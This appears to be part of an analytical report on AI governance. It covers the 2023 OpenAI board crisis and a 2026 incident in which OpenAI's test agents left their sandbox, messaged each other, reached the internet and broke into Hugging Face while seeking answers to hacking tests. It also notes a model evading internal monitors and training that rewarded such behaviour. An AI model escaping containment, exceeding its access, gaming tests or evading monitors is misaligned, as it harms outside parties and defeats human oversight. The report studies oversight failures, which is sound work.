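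But Sutskever, at least, did little joint work with them in those years. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on *LessWrong*, contains part of his sworn testimony from October 2025. He said he had dealt with Toner "not too frequently" in 2023 before they discussed Altman, and with McCauley no more often. He saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and didn't know where she had lived. He thought that neither woman always attended board meetings in person.

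In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether to remove her from the board, and at one point supported doing so. Within weeks he and Toner were working together to dismiss Altman.

Sutskever could fairly be called a near-stranger to Toner and McCauley, but the outside directors may have known each other better, which he was in a poor position to judge. The board had also been under some pressure before. McCauley testified about "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on Altman's behaviour.

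### How the concerns reached the outside directors

The outside directors already doubted that Altman was keeping them informed. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had objected to the lack of communication. Zilis works for a Musk company and has four children with him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

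Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Zilis and two other directors then left during 2023, which reduced the board from nine members to six and the votes needed for a majority from five to four. Sutskever and the three outside directors together had four votes.

That autumn, Sutskever took his concerns to Toner. She testified that the case against Altman rested on "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). After further talks, one of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots. Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, undermining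 his executives and setting them against each other. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The outside directors also spoke to Murati directly. On many points Sutskever was only repeating what Murati had told him, though the directors might reasonably have thought that two senior executives were confirming each other's accounts. Murati had heard one claim, about why Altman had left an earlier job, from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap.

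The memo also concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that month, and whether Altman had misrepresented the legal team's view of an internal safety review. Sutskever didn't ask the lawyer involved. At the deposition, he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but he admitted that he hadn't really known. His memo suggested that the directors might talk to certain employees, but he recalled no discussion with the directors about doing so. Asked why he hadn't approached the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

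The accusations may still be true. Murati stood by her criticisms at the trial, and the outside directors had their own experience of Altman to draw on. Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he hadn't tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Either way, the directors were about to make a decision that nearly everyone at the company would question, and they had checked little of the evidence they might need to defend it.

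### The five days

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority to remove a director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning.

Around noon on Friday, the directors told Altman by video call that he was fired, minutes before they made the news public. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, got very little notice. Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting, where he had to deny that it was a hostile takeover.

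On Saturday, investors and staff began pressing for Altman's return. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". At one meeting after the dismissal, the executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but he was sure OpenAI wasn't in them.

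On the Saturday or Sunday, the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made contact first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, and he recalled the other directors being much more supportive. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

On Sunday, the board announced that it stood by its decision and that Altman's lack of transparency had kept it from supervising the company. Murati, whom the directors had chosen as chief executive three days earlier, apparently refused to put her name to the announcement. She was trying to bring Altman back, and exchanged 78 text messages with him between Sunday evening and Monday morning. During the night she told him that things were going "very bad" and that the directors had explained to her why they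 thought he couldn't be chief executive. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire them to work under Altman. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and testified in 2026 that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

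On Tuesday, the remaining directors agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. The directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman didn't get their board seats back at that point, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

### What the lawyers found

Taylor and Summers oversaw that investigation and chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out, as OpenAI (2023) announced. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board.

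According to OpenAI's summary, the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development. OpenAI said the directors had acted within their authority and had accurately described their reasons in their public statement, but had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

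The lawyers also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board may have good reason to replace a chief executive without being obliged to. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the settlement that restored Altman. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but Zilis objected at the trial that the public had never learned what really happened.

The finding that the board didn't fire Altman over product safety is compatible with the directors' testimony, because they could doubt what he told them about safety without thinking any particular model was dangerous. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could rely on his word. A board that relies on the chief executive for its facts can't do much about safety once it doubts what he says.

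### The case for secrecy and speed

Sutskever didn't send the memo to Altman, because he expected Altman to "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". He sent it in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. Toner defended the secrecy on similar grounds in a 2024 podcast.

Their fear was reasonable. If Altman had won over any one of the four, the board would have split three to three. A proper inquiry would also have meant telling more people. If the directors had interviewed six employees, each with a 10% chance of alerting Altman, there would have been a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) that at least one of them did. Once Altman did find out, he had most of the staff and the main investor on his side within three days.

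But secrecy explains only some of what went wrong. The directors could have written a fuller explanation for staff without showing it to anyone. They could have agreed among themselves what to do if employees threatened to leave, and who would call Nadella. They might also have suspended Altman while lawyers investigated, which would have required secrecy only until the suspension began. Staff might have revolted against that too, but a suspension would have been easier to justify than a dismissal while the directors were still gathering evidence.

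When OpenAI's lawyer asked him to assess the process, Sutskever called it "rushed" and put this down to the board's inexperience "in board matters". He may have been readier than other board members to fault the process, because he was answering OpenAI's own lawyer and had regretted the dismissal since that same week. But WilmerHale's lawyers reached a similar conclusion about the timetable.

### The board against the five tests

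The board learned late of senior executives' concerns about Altman. Murati had given him a written list of complaints in September 2022, and Sutskever had been worried for at least a year before he went to Toner. The directors still had time to act, since dealing with a chief executive's dishonesty had no fixed deadline, but they had already missed the chance to question ChatGPT's launch.

The board members understood the accusations but not how weak some of the evidence was. They also misjudged how people would react. Sutskever hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He had helped found the company and worked there every day, so his mistake suggests that knowing the staff isn't enough to predict what they will do in a crisis.

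The directors decided in time and unanimously. They could hardly have kept the plan secret and signed together without some trust in each other. After Friday they did worse. They discussed Altman's return and a merger with a competitor, and then appointed an outsider. Altman texted Murati that Sunday night to ask why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if they meant to appoint someone else.

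The board failed completely to get others to carry out its decision. The interim chief executive worked against the decision, employees threatened to leave, and one of the four directors changed sides.

It is harder to judge whether the directors decided well given what they could have known. Removing a chief executive they couldn't believe may have been right, given their duty to the mission. But they could have asked more people about the claims in the memo and heard Altman's answers before making the dismissal final. Their evidence justified an investigation, but perhaps not a dismissal without one.

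### Was familiarity the missing thing?

The first view, that people who haven't worked together do worse under stress, fits what happened after the dismissal better than what happened before it. The four agreed to remove Altman without knowing how far each would go to keep him out. Unlike Sutskever, Toner was prepared to accept the company's destruction. More joint work, especially in an emergency, might have taught them this, but they could also have learned it by spending an hour before the vote discussing what they would do if most of the staff threatened to quit.

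Altman and Brockman also had relationships within OpenAI that the outside directors lacked, which worked against the board. Sutskever had known both men since OpenAI's founding in 2015, far longer than he had known the outside directors, and most employees knew Altman much better than they knew Toner or McCauley. Altman and Brockman drew on these relationships when they started making phone calls.

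People who hold the second view would point to the board's lack of a plan. OpenAI's voting rules worked as written, so four people who seldom saw each other could reach a valid decision. But they seem to have had no comparable rules for investigating a chief executive, preparing a successor or explaining a dismissal. OpenAI went from Altman to Murati to Shear and back to Altman in five days, and the staff complained in their letter about the second change as well as the first. A procedure would probably have prevented several of these mistakes. Murati testified that the board's process was neither transparent nor trustworthy, so a better one might have kept her support. But a procedure that gave the chief executive notice and a hearing could also have failed, because it would have given Altman time to organise resistance earlier.

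The third view explains the most. Directors who depended on Altman for information took a long time to act on their distrust, and then relied heavily on another executive's account. Their legal control of OpenAI gave them little practical power. Employees could leave and take the skills that made the company valuable, and Microsoft's offer of jobs meant they risked little by threatening to do so, which made the threat credible. Zilis recalled Nadella describing Microsoft's position around OpenAI as "below them, above them, around them". Even directors who had spent years handling emergencies together would have faced that threat. The outside directors' independence also seems to have mattered. The three held out longer than Sutskever, who worked at the company, although he testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his shares.

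But the third view doesn't excuse the board's silence. By Friday the directors knew a good deal that the staff didn't, and they shared almost none of it. They may have had little choice if explaining themselves would have exposed Murati as a source. She could have solved this by speaking up, but Toner testified that Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the board. Murati, for her part, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart.

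Toner said that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Toner is right, the relationship that mattered most was between the outside directors and Murati, whom they had chosen to take over. It resembles the tie between surgeon and scrub nurse in the study by Tuzcuoglu and colleagues. Before signing anything, the directors needed to know whether Murati would support the decision in front of her colleagues, and what she would need from the board to do so.

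## OpenAI's safety committee and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to hacking tests that OpenAI had set them. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity.

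The July 2026 crisis began among OpenAI's engineers, whereas its directors had set off the crisis of November 2023. The engineers had warnings for weeks and seem to have made the most important decisions before the break-in. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) exists to oversee such risks, but it was first publicly mentioned in connection with the incident on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done.

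### Eight weeks of warnings

Most of the facts come from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. OpenAI has reasons to describe its own mistakes gently, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main findings.

In May, agents in training started leaving messages for each other on a shared server and found ways to reach the internet. OpenAI hadn't meant to allow this. The table shows when people at the company noticed and who could have acted.

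| Date | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI | Who could have stopped the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | That team | Unclear |
| 27 June | An alarm went off. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required | On-call responders | Whoever they were advising, and perhaps the responders themselves |
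| 5 July | After a server crashed, responders found that it had been under unauthorised control and took it offline | Responders and the leaders of incident response | Those leaders, presumably |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | The same people | Whoever approved the restart |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | Nobody knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible | The same people as before, but they saw no reason to |
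| 19 July | Another alarm went off, and responders began stopping the tests | Responders | Responders, who did so |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face | Responders and, presumably, executives | Executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Everyone, including the SSC | Executives and the SSC |

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report, but the last column is partly guesswork based on who stopped things later. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear before. The SSC's legal powers probably covered the tests, but the committee couldn't use them on a problem it hadn't heard about.

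The advice of 27 June looks like the worst mistake in hindsight, but it is easy to imagine how someone made it. The alarm was for an agent scanning the network. Agents in a hacking test are meant to look for weaknesses, so once responders had traced the alarm to such a test, they may have thought the test explained the scanning. They were in much the same position as the two engineers in the earlier example, whose usual alarm had a new cause.

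The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. Responders had a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident, but OpenAI resumed the tests before the people in charge understood that agents had been cooperating and getting onto the internet. Agents were on the internet again within about a day, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

By the time of the restart, three groups had each seen part of the problem. The team in May had seen an agent use the message board and reach the internet. The on-call staff in June had connected the message board to the hacking tests. The leaders in July knew that someone or something had taken over a server, but according to OpenAI they didn't know about the message board, which the on-call staff had come across eight days earlier. OpenAI concluded in its post that some of the early signals "should have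 triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day it wrote only that they "could have".

Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in on its own. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At about 5 a.m. California time on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that eventually revealed what had happened. The agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems in the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the tests.

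All three alarms came on weekends, the second over the Independence Day holiday. The timing is probably a coincidence, but on-call staff who notice something strange on a weekend have fewer colleagues around to ask.

### What the committee did

The SSC must have known about the incident by 21 July, because OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that day that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and on their impact. Responders had made the link to Hugging Face only the day before, so "regularly" may have referred more to planned briefings than to past ones. When AI executives demanded more details a few days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting its review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee".

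On 28 July, OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the SSC and its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of the company's own safety leaders. The August technical report names both bodies as part of the process that reviewed the investigation and the repairs, but that passage doesn't include either body's conclusions. According to the report, OpenAI engaged the outside investigators, whereas after the 2023 crisis two directors oversaw the investigation and chose the law firm that carried it out. Based on OpenAI's statements, overseeing the review could have meant anything from reading a draft to questioning the investigators every week.

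The committee's part in the training pause is even less clear. After the incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI didn't mention the SSC when it announced the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The committee may have insisted on the pause, approved it or just heard about it. In July, OpenAI wrote about briefing the committee on controls that the company was already putting in place. That wording fits a decision by management better than one by the SSC.

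The next decision was whether to release Astra, a new model that was not involved in the break-in. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. No earlier model had received that rating. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, mentions the SSC.

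The committee nevertheless probably had some part in the release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. That wording dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and describes the committee as overseeing management's decisions. The agreements with the attorneys general also let it impose its own.

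In late September, OpenAI held back the follow-up model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks, which was also the agents' basic fault in July. OpenAI presented the delay as its own choice, but a company might say that whether or not its safety committee had asked for the delay.

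The most important missing fact is when the SSC first heard that agents were getting out of their test environments, which could have been any time between late May and 21 July. In September, Not For Private Gain couldn't tell whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures or had any part in the decisions that followed them. The campaign asked OpenAI to explain, in its first annual report on its mission, how it had kept the committee informed of each incident and what the committee had done in response. Outsiders can verify very little of what the committee did that summer, although Christiano wrote on joining it that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

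### Two delays and the question of staff

More is public about how the SSC handles releases. Kolter testified at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company hadn't pushed back.

This sworn testimony counts against the idea that part-time directors simply approve whatever management proposes. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and in the quoted testimony he doesn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee's authority, or the delays may have mattered too little to be worth an argument. A better test would be a delay that the company's leaders badly wanted to avoid.

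Kolter's examples also concern models being prepared for release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind the break-in, so a committee that organises its work around releases would have had no scheduled time to ask about it. In late 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the SSC dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" raised by very widely used AI systems (Fortune, 2025). A prototype used only by OpenAI's researchers could fall outside that description, even if the committee has the legal power to oversee it.

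Someone working for the committee full-time might have looked at such models anyway. Not For Private Gain reported no public evidence that the committee had full-time staff, and expressed doubt that part-time board members could provide enough oversight without them. The Foundation also had no chief executive and made its first full-time hires only in March.

The campaign also criticised testimony that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave at the trial. Asked whether the nonprofit employed anyone for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". That description is odd because the nonprofit's committee can stop the company from releasing a model, though Taylor was answering a question about research and may not have meant to play down the nonprofit's oversight.

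The lack of staff could matter a lot. If the SSC met for three hours a month, as in the middle estimate used earlier, its four members at the time would have spent a combined 12 hours a month in meetings. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, or 13 times as many. That person could have reviewed the company's security incidents every week and asked about the one on 27 June. This would have helped only if the company had given the committee's staff access to its incident records. Even then, an outsider might have accepted the same reassuring explanation that the responders did.

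Not For Private Gain is a critic of the restructuring, so it has an interest in finding fault. The committee may also have staff support that outsiders can't see, because the agreement under which the company lends staff to the nonprofit isn't public. Christiano has joined the SSC since the campaign published its criticism, but he is part-time too. In November, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI also began letting outside organisations, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research, examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. If these assessors can speak to the committee without going through management, they could do some of the work of a permanent staff.

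### How the SSC and the responders did

The five tests of competence give different results for the responders and for the SSC, and for the weeks before and after 19 July.

The company failed the first test, which was to learn of the problem in time. A team had seen disallowed behaviour six weeks before the restart of 7 July, but the people responsible for incident response didn't know about it. The warning would have been most useful in May, when the research model was still in training, because OpenAI later found that the training had rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the break-in. By late June, stopping the tests could have prevented an attack but couldn't have undone what the model had already learned. OpenAI's statements contain no sign that the SSC heard anything before 19 July, but they don't rule it out. The committee did hear early enough to influence the decisions on restarting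 training and releasing Astra.

The second test is whether people understood what they heard. The leaders of incident response treated the server takeover on 5 July as a security problem with a known vulnerability to fix. It was also an alignment problem, because agents were ignoring limits their makers had set, and OpenAI has since acknowledged needing specialists in both fields. The SSC happened to have both, in Nakasone and Kolter. If anyone had given the committee's four part-time directors all the facts, they might have been better placed to recognise the alignment problem than the people handling the incident.

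The responders on 19 July did reasonably well at deciding in time. The alarm came at dawn on a Sunday and they stopped the tests by late morning, which is quick for people, but the agents could do a lot of damage in that time. The SSC could be useful only afterwards, when OpenAI had weeks to decide what could safely restart.

The fourth test is whether others carry out the committee's decisions. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model and its close relatives had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. It was getting little use, and nothing suggests that anyone had hidden it. Still, a committee told on 23 July that everything was off would have been misinformed for six days. An oversight body therefore needs a way to check that a halt has happened, even when everyone means to obey it.

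The last test is whether the committee decided well given what it could know, here in releasing Astra. OpenAI had strong evidence in the model's favour. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, and checked whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, tried to do so in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

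But other evidence pointed the other way. OpenAI relied partly on reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and it found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was also meant to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the top rating, but Not For Private Gain noted that the company had given Astra that rating without doing so.

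A careful committee could have approved the release on this evidence, especially with the extra safeguards, or asked for the new rules first. The SSC's reasons aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it weighed these points or merely accepted management's conclusion.

### Would knowing each other have helped?

Probably nobody told the SSC's members about the problem before 19 July. If so, knowing each other better could have changed almost nothing before then. This part of the case supports the third view, that access to information matters more than acquaintance.

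How well the members knew each other might have mattered if the company had told the committee about the server on 5 July. They would have had less than two days, over a holiday weekend, to reach each other, question the responders and decide whether to object to the restart. Kolter and Nakasone would have had to combine what each understood about the agents and the intrusion. They had served together for almost two years, which would probably have helped. But a rule that tests stay off until the committee has met would have helped more, because it would have removed the time pressure.

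Relationships between staff teams may have mattered more. By 27 June the company had the knowledge it needed, but no single group had all of it. If a responder on call that Saturday had known someone on the team that saw the behaviour in May, a short conversation might have shown that the behaviour was part of a pattern. The leaders could have learned about the message board in the same way before they restarted the tests. This is transactive memory at the level of a whole company. Brown's exercises with emergency services suggest that familiarity between teams makes such exchanges easier.

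An invented example shows why ties between staff teams could matter more than ties within the committee. Suppose a warning has to pass from a researcher to a team leader, the head of incident response, an executive and the SSC's chair, in turn. If each person passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the head of incident response 64% of the time (0.8²) and the chair 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If people in the company know each other better and each passes it on 90% of the time, the figures rise to 81% and 66%, while closer ties among committee members would not change them.

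There are good reasons to doubt that acquaintance alone would have been enough. The team in May may not have thought its observation worth passing on. Models often look for shortcuts in training, and according to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". People who often see odd behaviour stop finding it odd, and colleagues who know each other well can reassure each other that it's normal. The situation was also new, and Bray and colleagues found that familiarity speeds up decisions less when uncertainty is high. A rule that staff must report any unauthorised internet access by an agent would have worked even between strangers. OpenAI has since adopted similar response rules. It also believes that if its present monitoring had been running on these tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in,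 without anyone needing to know whom to call.

Staff turnover probably doesn't explain the missed warnings either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Not For Private Gain notes that the head of safety systems announced his departure a few days before the break-in. Changes like these can break up the relationships people rely on to pass on warnings, but the team in May and the on-call staff in June had seen the signs before these changes happened.

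A later dispute over how freely OpenAI's staff may talk could matter more in a future crisis. A week after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and two other bodies in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which appears to date from October 2026. All three had worked on safety and alignment, and two had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote that the company had been developing its policies on the investigation "in real time", and that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts.

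The three were defending their own conduct, so this is only their side. But Balesni also wrote that he had discussed some of his work with board members and senior executives while at OpenAI, which means at least one researcher could reach directors without going through managers. If staff now think such conversations could get them fired, the SSC will depend even more on what management chooses to tell it.

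## Remedies: rehearsals and standing relationships

A rehearsal might have exposed some of the problems in OpenAI's two crises. If the four directors who dismissed Altman had spent an afternoon rehearsing the weekend that followed, one of them would probably have asked who would explain the decision to the staff. If the people who handled the server takeover in July 2026 had practised with colleagues from other teams, they might have known whom to ask about agents behaving oddly. Rehearsals also let near-strangers work together under pressure before a real crisis.

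Researchers can test this remedy more directly than most, by training some teams, leaving others alone and comparing the two.

### What training does for a team

McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance*, pooled such comparisons from 51 articles, which covered 72 training programmes and 8,439 people. They left out programmes that also taught the technical side of a job, so that any gains would come from better teamwork. They expressed each result as an effect size:

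*d* = (average score of trained teams − average score of untrained teams) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely teams' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, *d* determines what percentage of untrained teams the average trained team would beat. If training had no effect, the average trained team would beat 50% of them.

| What researchers measured | Average effect | Untrained teams that the average trained team beats |
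|---|---|---|
| How well members worked together | 0.68 | 75% |
| The same, without two extreme results | 0.55 | 71% |
| How well the team did its task | 0.92 | 82% |
| The same, without five extreme results | 0.58 | 72% |

The lower figures are safer to use because five unusual programmes out of 50 accounted for more than a third of the average effect on performance. An effect of 0.55 or 0.58 is still worthwhile, since a randomly chosen trained team would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 65% of the time.

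Training through workshops (effect size 0.50), reviews of the team's own work (0.64) and simulations (0.78) significantly improved how well people worked together, but lectures did not (0.19). A committee will therefore probably gain little from a consultant's presentation on crisis management.

After training, new teams improved their teamwork about twice as much as established ones (0.67 against 0.33), but established teams improved more at their task (0.99 against 0.54). The evidence on task performance is weak because only six of the programmes behind it involved established teams. Still, training seems worthwhile for both the SSC's four longer-serving members and OpenAI's newly enlarged board.

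Few of these teams resembled a board. More than half of the programmes that measured performance took place in laboratories, and only three of the others were in industry. Most of the researchers also measured results soon after the training, so McEwan and colleagues couldn't say how long the benefits last. *Interprofessional teamwork in the trauma setting*, a review of research on hospital trauma teams, describes five studies of classroom-based training, only one of which reported an effect lasting 24 months. Directors who train once, in their first month, may have lost most of the benefit by the time a crisis comes.

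### Reviewing what just happened

An after-action review is a discussion in which a team goes over a recent event, real or simulated, to learn from it. The US military developed the practice. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) reports that a meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur found an average effect of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.95). By the same calculation as before, the average team that holds reviews would beat 79% of those that don't. But results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.83. If the results followed a bell curve, about one in six would have shown no benefit or some harm, though chance explains part of that spread.

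*Debriefs*, a paper on the same practice, cites another meta-analysis for the claim that good reviews make teams 25% more effective. The figure may refer to a rise in ranking rather than 25% better results. An effect of about 0.67 standard deviations would move a team from the middle of the ranking to the 75th percentile, past 25% of the other teams.

A review can be simple. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, lists the main questions as what the team expected to happen, what did happen, what went well, and what it could do better. Reviews work better when the team works from a recording or documents rather than memory. Teams also learn more when they lead the review themselves, but the amount of structure hardly matters.

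Most of the rigorous studies took place in training, often with soldiers or medical staff, but some involved business decision-making exercises, which are closer to a board's work. Reviews could also partly make up for a board's slow feedback, because a committee can learn the same evening that a member had an important fact and didn't mention it.

### Do the same people have to train together?

In *Should they stay or should they go now?*, Joshi and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 46 surgical and emergency trainees either to eight teams that stayed together or to seven whose members changed. All of them treated three simulated trauma patients. Teamwork scores rose by 9 points on a 100-point scale in the stable teams and by 4.9 in the changing ones, and both gains were statistically significant.

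The study's summary also reports that clinical effectiveness rose significantly in the stable teams (by 15.2 points) but not in the changing ones (8.7 points). This can't be right, because the same summary gives the overall change as a fall of 1.1 points. The average of the two gains, weighted by the number of teams, is (8 × 15.2 + 7 × 8.7) ÷ 15 = 12.2 points, which matches the overall gain given for situation awareness (how well members knew what was going on). So the summary probably attaches the figures to the wrong measure, and clinical effectiveness may not have improved at all.

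The trial had only 15 teams, but it suggests that people gain something from training with anybody and perhaps more from training with the colleagues they will work with. Hospitals often can't arrange the second kind of training. Van Maarseveen, Huijsmans and colleagues (2022), in *Variation of in-hospital trauma team staffing*, watched videos of 32 consecutive resuscitations at a Dutch trauma centre and found 32 different teams. They suggested that regular training might make up for the changing membership, but didn't test the idea. A committee of five doesn't have this problem, because the same five members would rehearse together and handle the crisis.

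### A tabletop exercise for a safety committee

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. An exercise for a body like the SSC could take three hours and base its scenario on the events of July 2026, with the details changed so that nobody can just recite what OpenAI should have done. In this version, agents have been using an internal server to exchange messages and reach the internet. At first, only the facilitator, an outsider chosen by the committee, knows this.

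| Time in the story | What the members learn | What they have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 4 p.m. | An executive tells the chair that a server crashed and engineers are rebuilding it. One member is on a long flight | Whether to meet, and who covers for the missing member |
| Saturday, 8 p.m. | A two-page briefing describes a security flaw, now fixed, and recommends restarting tests on Monday at 9 a.m. | What else to ask for, and from whom |
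| Sunday, 11 a.m. | Anyone who asked for the new server's logs sees three failed attempts to reach the internet | Whether to postpone the restart |
| Sunday, 6 p.m. | A reporter calls, and management explains what a week's delay would cost | What to say, and to whom |
| Monday, 8 a.m. | The last hour before the restart | Whether to allow it, and how to check that staff obey a halt |

The failed attempts are a clue. OpenAI lists three that happened on its rebuilt server on 6 July, about 35 hours before agents reached the internet.

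The people who would brief the committee in a real crisis should play themselves, including an on-call engineer, the head of security, an alignment researcher and a company lawyer. The facilitator plays everyone else and controls the clock, moving it forward even if the members are still arguing. If they haven't voted by Monday at nine, the tests restart, which teaches them the difference between choosing to wait and failing to agree.

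The facilitator should also give each participant different facts. The engineer might know about an alarm like the one on 27 June, which responders traced to agents moving through the network using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The researcher might have seen an agent on the internet in May. Neither fact is very alarming on its own. Groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows. Grote and Kozlowski cite a meta-analysis in which groups that did so were eight times less likely to reach the right decision than groups whose members all had every fact. The exercise would show the committee whether its questions bring out such facts.

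Afterwards the members can compare their decisions with a record of who knew what at each point. They can do well without guessing the secret. For example, postponing the restart simply because nobody could explain the three attempts would have been a sound decision.

### Who rehearses already

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, promotes tabletop exercises about AI. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents these exercises alongside questions that an incident policy should answer, such as who makes decisions during an incident and who is accountable for the response. Even a badly designed exercise would quickly show a company whether its staff and directors answer these questions the same way.

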